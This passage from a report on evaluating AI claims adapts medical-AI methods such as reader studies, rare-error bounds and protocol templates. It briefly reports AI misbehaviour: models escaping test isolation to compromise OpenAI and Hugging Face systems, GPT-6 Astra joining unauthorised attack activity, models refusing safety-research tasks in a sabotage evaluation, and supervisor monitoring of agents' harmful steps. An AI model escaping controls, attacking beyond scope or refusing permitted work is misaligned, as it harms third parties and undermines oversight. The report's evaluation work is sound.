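A score of 100% is therefore not a sensible target. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 77% means p² + (1 − p)² = 0.77, and p is about 0.87. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, and a perfect judge would score only about 87%. If the researchers share misconceptions, their agreement rate overstates their accuracy.

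Dropping the doubtful pairs is like dropping ambiguous mammograms from a test set. This makes the labels cleaner, but a model that does well on the remaining pairs might still be little help with close decisions, where a researcher would most want a second opinion.

Later events can sometimes serve as a reference standard, as follow-up does in medicine. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which the researchers compared with the papers that people published in 2026. A good idea that everyone else had overlooked would score badly in this comparison, so blinded experts also reviewed the proposals. They gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper. Overlooked good ideas are therefore unlikely to explain the agents' poor results, though the experts may have shared the field's blind spots.

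### Letting the original authors grade

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose graders who knew the research questions unusually well. They took the questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, an AI that carries out a series of actions by itself. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it had been submitted to a leading conference.

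The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that an agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Newer models may do better.

The authors who graded the papers knew that an AI had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a very small sample. The scores were so low that bias probably didn't decide the outcome, but it could easily decide a closer case. Mixing the agent's paper with attempts by other human researchers would show whether the graders can recognise good work that differs from their own.

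The same problem affects the AI reviewers that the agents consulted. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. A reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same, so this result isn't evidence of good judgement. In medical terms, the experiment measured the tool's sensitivity to bad papers but couldn't measure its specificity.

Ordinary peer review is blind but much noisier. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can exploit this noise by submitting many weak papers and announcing any that are accepted. If each has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one success. The remedy is to keep a record of every attempt, as the FDA does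 for test data.

### What carries over to the next version

New versions of a model can appear within weeks of a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can complete attacks on simulated networks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. But the later version also completed a simulation that no previous model had, which is better evidence of a real change.

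A model's failures are weaker evidence about its successor than its successes are. If a model could do something dangerous, it is prudent to assume that its successor can too, but a successor may succeed where the older model failed. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the institute's hardest simulated network, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run.

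The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend. Doubling every 4.7 months, capabilities would grow about 2.4-fold in six months. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider updating its risk reports at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities, a requirement that matters more than the six-month review at this pace.

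Good behaviour in earlier models may not carry over to newer ones either. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took part in unauthorised attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Each time a model changes, researchers have to measure it again, but they can reuse private test cases, reference answers and, unless the model's advice has changed a lot, much of what they have learned about users.

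The FDA's change control plans are harder to copy, because they require the maker to know in advance what will change. A new general-purpose model might become better at coding and less likely to express uncertainty without anyone planning either change. A developer could still commit in advance to tests that every version must pass. Customers also need to know when the version changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's update can alter an AI tool without the electricity company's own change process detecting it.

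### When no reader checks the output

If an agent pays a company's invoices by itself, there is no aided reader to study. The obvious alternative is to compare the agent with the staff who pay the invoices now, and to assign tasks at random, as METR did in its trial with developers. The researchers would measure the time saved, the number of wrong payments and the cost of reversing them.

Silent running works less well for agents than for diagnostic software. An AI can score a mammogram without affecting the patient's care. But if the invoice agent needs to ask a supplier for a missing form, the supplier never receives the request in a silent test, so researchers can't see what the agent would do with the reply. They can simulate the supplier, or give the agent limited authority over small, easily reversed payments. Both are useful, but neither shows how the agent would handle the largest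 payments.

If a person supervises the agent, the supervisor takes the role of the reader. Researchers can insert harmful actions into records of the agent's work and measure how many the supervisor catches and how many harmless actions the supervisor blocks. If an agent takes 200 steps per task and one step in 1,000 is harmful, about 18% of tasks would include a harmful step. If the supervisor caught 80% of these steps, about 4% of tasks would still include one that was missed. The supervisor's sensitivity might be far lower in practice than in the study, since radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, and harmful steps may be even rarer.

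Tests of an agent's behaviour also need to account for tasks it won't do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but two of the models often refused to take part in the research. A refusal resembles a retinal photograph that the AI can't grade. Leaving refusals out of the results can make the sabotage rate look more certain than it is, and counting them as good behaviour hides the fact that the model didn't do the task.

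Readers in a laboratory study can't hurt the patients whose old images they interpret, but testing an AI agent can cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cyber tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Researchers who test agents therefore need to treat the test environment as a possible source of accidents.

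### Claims about danger

Most medical studies of AI test for a benefit, whereas many evaluations of frontier models test for a dangerous capability. In those evaluations, the worse error is a false negative, because a model that could do serious harm would be judged safe. Researchers should therefore give the model good tools, plenty of time and several attempts. These conditions would exaggerate a claim of benefit, but they may be appropriate when testing for danger.

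False positives also cause harm. Security teams can use a capable model to find and repair weaknesses, so withholding it may leave systems exposed. But a developer can often limit access while it gathers more evidence. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra had reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability, a designation that requires stronger safeguards. The company had previously thought that Astra "might reach" that level.

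AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a laboratory result can establish. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberate way in. A pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions differed from those an attacker would face.

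| Condition in the test | Likely effect on an estimate of the real danger |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Too high for ordinary users, but reasonable for someone who gets around the safeguards |
| No security team watching | Too high |
| A setup error gave the model a head start | Too high, unless it would have gained that access anyway |
| No human help | Too low for a skilled attacker working with the model |

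Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But all 12 runs used the same network, so the result resembles 12 readings of a single mammogram. More runs would give a more precise rate for Zero Energy but almost no information about other networks.

Other tests of the same family of models were less alarming. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The targets differed from AISI's, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, barely higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. AISI's test didn't measure this ability because it had no defenders to evade. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took more than 15 hours, which might give an alert security team time to respond.

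The AISI result is strong evidence that the model can break into a well-defended network without human help, which is enough to justify strict safeguards, but it is weak evidence about how often attacks on real companies would succeed. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) likewise says that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. Repeating the test with the setup error fixed and defenders present would narrow the gap between test and real-world conditions, and researchers could do this without waiting for a real attack.

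### Approval, liability or safety cases

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has argued for FDA-style approval of the most capable models before release. AI Now, a US institute, also draws on the FDA's experience and argues that regulators have the most leverage before a product reaches the market. The MONITOR Act, a bill before Congress, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to the news site Transformer.

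This approach assumes that tests before release can reveal the serious problems, and that the model people use will be close enough to the one the regulator tested. The first assumption is more plausible for danger than for benefit, because a regulator could test every frontier model for a short list of dangerous capabilities but not for every use that might help someone. This kind of approval would be based on the worst hazards, so hospitals would still need separate evidence that a product helps patients.

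Others would rely mainly on monitoring and legal liability after release. Real use provides evidence that laboratory tests can't, and developers who have to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. But this approach works only if people notice the harm, can trace it to the model, and can repair it or compensate the victims. The FDA rejected Harrison.ai's petition partly because radiologists often can't tell when software is wrong. A large cyberattack would be easier to notice, but it might be impossible to trace it to a particular model or to compensate the victims in full.

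Liability is also easier to assign when everyone has stated their assumptions. Raman and colleagues suggest that their form for benchmarks could help regulators decide who is responsible. If a developer had tested a model only with complete patient histories and said so, a hospital that used it with incomplete ones would find it harder to blame the developer.

Developers increasingly offer safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a process that includes safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI's earlier *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

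A safety case can bring together evidence that no single test provides, such as results on dangerous capabilities, the strength of the safeguards and the supervisor's success at catching errors. It depends on the developer including unfavourable results and identifying the important ways the system could fail. Outside auditors can check for omitted results if they see the complete record of tests. Overlooked types of failure are harder to find, because an auditor who checks only the developer's argument may miss the same ones.

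OpenAI has begun letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its models and safeguards from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These are the right subjects, but assessors' independence is easier to trust when a developer can't choose them or drop those it dislikes. Auditors also need to know which standard applies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the framework it uses to meet legal requirements.

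Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit can establish whether a developer follows its own procedures, but the developer may release and retire several models between audits. Evidence about a particular model would have to come from tests before its release, which is one reason the three approaches are more compatible than they seem. OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that run such tests.

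## Evaluation templates for frontier AI claims

Researchers who test medical AI already have detailed checklists for writing up their studies. Each covers a particular kind of evidence:

- STARD-AI covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025), an entry in a library of such checklists.
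- TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that build, tune, prompt or evaluate language models for healthcare. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) present it in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*.
- CHART covers studies that put health questions to a chatbot and judge its answers. It comes from Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*.
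- DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in which an AI's advice affects real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*.
- CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) present it in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*.

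None of these checklists sets a pass mark. A trial could satisfy every item in CONSORT-AI and still report that the AI doubled the number of errors. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report an analysis of the AI's errors, but those who did none can comply by explaining why. Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence to DECIDE-AI as a sign that a study's methods are good.

The checklists are still useful because many studies leave out details needed to repeat them. Huo and colleagues reviewed 137 chatbot studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the questions or the number of chat sessions. Newer studies may not be much better. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found none that reported its prompts in full and only one that cited a reporting guideline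 for language models.

The two templates below go further and specify how much evidence a claim needs. They are this report's own proposal, based on these checklists, the FDA's guidance on reader studies and the ways such studies have misled people. No regulator has adopted them, and the worked examples use invented numbers.

### Matching a claim to its evidence

| Claim | Least sufficient design | Comparator | Endpoint | What would defeat the claim |
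|---|---|---|---|---|
| It scores well on this test | A fixed version answers cases its developers have not seen | Other systems, or a score set in advance | Accuracy, with serious errors counted separately | The cases were in the training data, the answer key is wrong, or the score stays high without the information needed to answer |
| It matches experts on these cases | The AI and several experts judge the same cases from the same information | Experts of the kind who do the work now | Difference in accuracy, with a non-inferiority margin | The interval includes a loss larger than the margin, or the experts lacked information they normally have |
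| It improves experts' decisions | A reader study with a crossover | Similar experts with their usual tools | Quality of the final decision | Final decisions do not improve, or one kind of error falls while a worse kind rises |
| It works in routine use | A prospective study at several ordinary sites | Staff without the AI during the same period | Errors, workload and how often staff follow the advice | The gain disappears outside the laboratory, or staff stop reading the alerts |
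| It improves outcomes | A randomised trial | Current practice | What happens to the patient or client | The interval includes no benefit |
| It may act without review | A silent run on consecutive cases, then live use with limited authority | The people who do the work now, with whatever tools they use | Upper limit on the rate of serious errors, and the cost of reversing them | The limit is too high, or nobody notices errors in time to reverse them |

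The second column gives the minimum design needed to support each claim, though a dangerous use may require a stronger one. Not every product has to satisfy every row. A company that only wants to say its model scores well on a test can stop at the first.

The table gives sensible answers when applied to past cases. The early evidence for computer-aided detection in mammography belongs in the first row, although radiologists bought the software to improve their decisions. The Swedish MASAI trial supports a non-inferiority claim about interval cancers, but it does not yet support any claim about deaths.

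The row on outcomes has an exception, because earlier trials can sometimes show that better decisions lead to better outcomes. A developer who relies on such trials should name them and show that they covered similar patients. The Nairobi trial showed that better decisions on paper are not enough to establish better outcomes.

Developers should fill in the last column before they see any results. Otherwise they can respond to a disappointing main endpoint by promoting a secondary one.

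### How many cases rule out a rare error

An AI that acts alone may need an error rate so low that a test of ordinary size would contain no errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p, this limit is about 3/n, the figure used earlier, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

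*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 clean trials to put the rate below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

A single error changes the calculation a good deal.

| Serious errors seen | Upper limit on the rate | Upper limit after 3,000 cases | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
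|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.0 per 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1.6 per 1,000 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.1 per 1,000 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 2.6 per 1,000 | about 7,750 |

A developer who responds to one error in 3,000 cases by testing 1,740 more, and passes the AI if those contain no errors, gives it a second chance that the 95% limit doesn't account for. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the AI would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that figure again.

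The temptation is understandable because the strict rule also rejects good systems. An AI with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still make at least one error in 3,000 cases about a quarter of the time. The solution is to plan the extension beforehand. The AI could pass with no errors in the first 3,400 cases, or with one error in a total of 5,330. A system with an error rate at the limit would then pass 5% of the time, and the safer one 91%.

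The rule also requires counting only the cases the AI could have missed. Suppose 2% of patients need urgent care, and an AI misses none of them among 3,000 consecutive patients. Only 60 of those patients needed urgent care, so the upper limit on the share of urgent patients the AI misses is 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 urgent patients, which would mean testing the AI on 15,000 consecutive patients.

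The cases also have to be independent. Three thousand rewordings of 100 scenarios provide much less information than 3,000 different scenarios. Kaur adds that the test inputs have to represent those in real use, and that success has to extend beyond the prompts tested. Kaur audited eight safety test suites and found them large enough for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones. No failures on 520 prompts, the size of one suite, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57%.

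For the rarest harms, a targeted search can be more informative than a larger sample. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a search that finds harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this search finds nothing, that result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test that has to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. To estimate these percentages for a real search, researchers could try it on models in which colleagues had planted faults.

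*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes another way to decide when to stop testing. Testers keep updating an upper limit on the chance that the next case reveals a failure they have not seen before, and stop when it falls below a threshold. The method controls the risk of stopping too early, so testers can check the limit as they go. But it addresses only new failures, and an AI could pass while making a known error in one case out of ten. The rate of known errors therefore needs a separate limit.

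### A one-page protocol

The FDA's guidance on reader studies is a good model for a general protocol. Besides the items described earlier, the FDA asks for a fallback in case the statistical assumptions turn out to be wrong. The template below adds the later stages.

| Item | What to write down before the study |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The task, the users, the setting, and any uses the claim excludes |
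| Locked version | The model, its date, instructions, tools, data sources and settings |
| Users | Their profession and experience, and the training they will get |
| Cases | Their source, who selects them, and the share that are serious or difficult |
| Reference standard | How to establish the right answer, using people who are not readers in the study |
| Control arm | The work as people do it now |
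| Endpoint and margin | One main measure, the result that counts as success, and the largest acceptable loss elsewhere |
| Readers and cases | The number of each, with the calculation behind it |
| Access to test data | Who can see the cases, how often anyone may use them, and who keeps the log |
| Field phase | The sites, the comparison, and the evidence needed to begin |
| Stopping rule | What pauses or ends the study, and who decides |
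| Monitoring | What to measure after introduction, how often, and who sees the results |
| Retest | The changes that require new evidence |

Vasey and colleagues accept changes to an AI during early, small evaluations if the changes are safe and the researchers report them. They also consider a comparison group optional at that stage, because such studies are usually too small to show whether the AI works better than current practice. A team could therefore spend its first few weeks in the field fixing problems, then lock the AI version and begin the study that tests the claim.

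The amount of retesting should depend on what has changed. If a company has changed only how its software displays results, the FDA suggests that retesting with new readers on the same cases may be enough. If the company has retrained the algorithm, the agency encourages testing on new cases. For language models, changing the instructions should usually count as retraining, because it can alter every answer.

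Below, the protocol is filled in for a model that advises clinicians on urgent referrals and another that reviews contracts for lawyers.

| Item | Urgent referrals | Contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Advises primary care clinicians whether an adult needs to go to hospital the same day; not for pregnancy or for direct use by patients | Flags serious problems in supply contracts for the buyer's lawyers; not for drafting or lawsuits |
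| Locked version | One dated model, its instructions and the referral guidelines it can search | One dated model, its instructions and the company's list of acceptable terms |
| Users | Doctors and nurses from at least ten clinics, with an hour's training | Commercial lawyers who review such contracts every month, with an hour's training |
| Cases | 200 past consultations, 100 of them urgent, with only the information available at the time | 40 contracts with about 120 serious problems, some of them planted |
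| Reference standard | Hospital records and follow-up after 30 days, judged by three doctors who do not see the AI's advice | The planted problems, plus those that at least two of three senior lawyers find independently |
| Control arm | The same clinicians with their usual guidelines | The same lawyers with their usual search tools |
| Endpoint and margin | Share of urgent patients referred, which should rise by five points; specificity may fall by less than five | Share of serious problems in the lawyer's final list, which should rise by ten points; at most one more false alarm per contract |
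| Readers and cases | 20 clinicians judge every case twice, at least four weeks apart, half starting with the AI | 16 lawyers review every contract once, half of the contracts with the AI |
| Access to test data | A university holds the cases; the developer sees only summary results | The provider may not keep the contracts or train on them; each contract retires after three studies |
| Field phase | Starts if the AI dismisses none of 300 further patients with a listed warning sign in their notes; a silent month, then 27,000 consultations with clinicians assigned at random | 1,500 contracts, with teams starting in random order; a second lawyer rechecks 300 without seeing the AI's output |
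| Stopping rule | An independent doctor pauses the study if the advice leads a clinician to cancel a correct referral and the patient suffers serious harm | The head of legal pauses the study if a lawyer relies on an invented clause, or if missed problems clearly increase |
| Monitoring | Monthly referral rates, and a review of every emergency admission within a week of a consultation without a referral | Monthly rechecks of a random sample, and time spent on each contract |
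| Retest | New model, instructions or guidelines: new cases. New users or patients: a new reader study | New model or instructions: new cases. New type of contract: new cases and a new reader study |

### Advising on urgent referrals

With 20 clinicians and 100 urgent cases, the reader study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 80% to 85%. This estimate comes from the variance model for reader studies, assuming that the AI's effect varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of about three percentage points and that clinicians' errors on the same cases are moderately correlated. A pilot would have to replace these assumptions with measured values.

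The five-point margin for specificity is acceptable in the laboratory but would be much too loose in a clinic. If 2% of patients need urgent care, a five-point rise in sensitivity means one more correct referral per 1,000 patients, while a five-point fall in specificity means 49 more unnecessary ones. The field phase therefore needs a stricter limit, such as ten extra referrals per 1,000 consultations.

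That limit determines the size of the field phase. If clinicians now refer 6% of patients and the AI leaves this rate unchanged, the field phase would need about 27,000 consultations to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of one percentage point. This total includes a 50% increase to account for similarities among patients of the same clinician.

The field phase would still be too small to show that clinicians miss fewer emergencies. It would include about 270 urgent patients in each group, but detecting a rise in sensitivity from 80% to 85% takes about 900 in each group. If both parts of the study succeeded, the developer could say that the AI improves clinicians' decisions on study cases and adds fewer than ten referrals per 1,000 in routine use. To claim that it prevents missed emergencies in routine use, the developer would need a study of more than 90,000 consultations.

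The study also needs cases with missing information. Sivanathan and colleagues recommend that researchers deliberately withhold varying amounts of information. In this study, the researchers could remove a warning sign from a patient's notes and check whether the AI prompts the clinician to ask about it. If they use simulated patients, Sivanathan and colleagues want them to check that clinicians can't tell the transcripts from real ones, that dangerous conditions appear at realistic rates, and that results on the simulator predict results with real patients.

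Measuring only safety can reward an AI for avoiding firm answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, told four models to list missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions when the evidence was insufficient. According to an AI judge, the share of unsafe, overconfident answers fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. But in cases with complete information, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5 had almost no decline, while Gemini 3.5 Flash fell by 58 percentage points.

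The estimated improvement also depended on the judge. It was 13.1 points with a second AI judge, about half the estimate from the first. In a sample that clinicians reviewed, the first judge had flagged every answer the clinicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe. For urgent referrals, an AI judge could therefore help find answers that deserve a closer look, but doctors should decide which are errors.

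### Reviewing contracts

Contract review has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm that a clause is dangerous. A court ruling might eventually show this, but most bad clauses never reach a court. Researchers can instead plant problems in contracts or have a panel of senior lawyers identify existing ones. Planted problems have a known answer, though they may be easier to find than natural ones. Problems identified by the panel are more realistic, but the panel may miss the same things as the lawyers in the study. Researchers should report results for the two kinds separately. If the AI helps only with planted problems, the claim that it improves contract review is in doubt.

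Lawyers would review each contract only once, because a lawyer is likely to remember an unusual contract for longer than a radiologist remembers a mammogram. Each lawyer would review 20 contracts with the AI and 20 without, and a different random half of the lawyers would have the AI for each contract. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of problems found. This assumes the AI's effect has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between problems and five between lawyers. Under these assumptions, adding contracts would improve precision more than adding lawyers.

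Omissions are the main danger. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test of 4,249 medical management decisions in which 76.6% of the AI models' errors were failures to recommend something necessary. Omissions are also harder to catch. For example, a lawyer can quickly check a clause the AI quoted but has to read the whole contract to find one it missed.

This is why the protocol monitors review time. If reviews that used to take 45 minutes now take ten, lawyers are probably reading only the flagged clauses. The AI alone is then deciding which clauses are safe, and that use requires the evidence in the last row of the first template. A company might want to use the AI this way, but it should decide to do so openly rather than let it happen gradually.

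Rechecking 300 contracts sets only a modest limit on the rate of rare errors. If the second lawyer found no ruinous terms that the first had missed, the upper limit on the share of contracts with such a miss would be 1%. But the second lawyer might also miss some, and catching only 80% of them would raise the limit to 1.25%. The limit would be higher still if both lawyers tended to miss the same terms.

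### Scaling the evidence to the harm

The evidence needed for a use depends on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely the user is to notice it in time. The numbers in the table are judgements, but they show how the evidence requirements could rise.

| Use | If the AI is wrong | Evidence before ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a team's meetings | Someone who attended notices and corrects it | 60 of the team's own meetings without a serious error, for an upper limit of 5% |
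| Flagging problems in contracts | The loss may be large, and hard to reverse after signature | A reader study and a field phase with 300 rechecked contracts |
| Advising on urgent referrals | A patient may die before anyone notices | A reader study, 300 cases with warning signs, and a randomised field phase |
| Changing drug doses without review | A patient may die, and no clinician checks the decision | A comparison with current staff, 3,000 cases without a serious error, then live use with limited authority |

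The acceptable rate of serious errors should also depend on the number of uses. With an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, a service that handles a million cases a year could make 1,000 serious errors without exceeding it. A national service should therefore meet a stricter limit than a single clinic, and it will also have more cases to use as evidence that it does.

Developers often point out that a person will check the AI's output, but this reduces risk only as far as the person catches errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the person checking would miss the problem in 20%. Both would fail in 2% of cases if these failures were independent, but could fail in as many as 10% if the person tended to miss the same difficult cases as the AI. *R-BED* recommends using the whole range from 0% to 10% unless there is evidence of independence. A reader study can narrow that range because it measures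 how often errors reach the final decision.

*R-BED* also holds that a small expected value never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out surgery, which always carries some risk of death. A more workable rule would set a separate limit for irreversible harms, so that a developer can't offset a few deaths with many minutes saved. The limit could start from the rate at which people cause the same harm now.

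### Cost, competition and delay

These studies are expensive. The 20 clinicians in the referral study would make 8,000 judgements. At four minutes each, that is about 530 hours, or $80,000 at $150 an hour. The lawyers' 480 hours would cost $144,000 at $300 an hour. The field phases would cost more.

Most uses don't need a study of this kind. For meeting summaries, one person could compare 60 summaries with recordings or notes in about ten hours. The protocol would need only five lines: the use, the version, the source of the cases, the errors that count as serious, and the changes that require a new check. One serious error among the 60 would raise the upper limit on the rate of serious errors from about 5% to almost 8%, which the team might still accept if errors are easy to correct.

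Organisations that need a full study can share its cost. Ten hospitals that plan to use a model in the same way need one reader study between them, plus a short local check at each. They need another reader study for a new version only if its advice has changed enough to affect how clinicians respond.

Large firms would still have an advantage. An $80,000 study costs $80 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers and $8,000 per customer for a company with ten. A professional association or public body could reduce this advantage by keeping private test cases, recruiting the readers and charging fees in proportion to revenue. Evidence tied to specific claims can also help small companies, because a specialist product with a good study could compete with a well-known model that has only general benchmark scores.

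Delaying an AI's introduction can harm people too. If the AI would lead to one more correct urgent referral per 1,000 consultations, a health service with a million consultations a year would miss 500 correct referrals by waiting six months. If it instead led clinicians to make one fewer correct urgent referral per 1,000, introducing it six months early would do the same amount of harm, and nobody knows before the study which effect it would have.

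Provisional use is a reasonable answer when early results are good and people can still catch or reverse most errors. A regulator or hospital group could allow the AI at a limited number of sites for a year, on the following conditions:

- The AI has passed its test on new cases and a small reader study.
- The sites introduce it in random order and publish their results.
- Independent experts check a random sample of decisions, including those where the AI raised no concern.
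- Permission ends after a year unless the results justify renewal.

The random checks are there because users often can't tell when the software is wrong. The expiry date matters because products tend to stay in use once people have paid for them and adapted their work to them, as computer-aided detection in mammography did.

Provisional use would be a poor choice for an AI that changes drug doses without review, since the first sign of an error might be a death. Such a system could instead run silently during the same period, while staff kept making the decisions.

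Pooling helps most with rare errors. A hospital that checks 100 cases a month would need 30 months to reach 3,000, and by then the model would probably have been replaced. Thirty such hospitals using the same version would reach that number in a month if they combined their checks.
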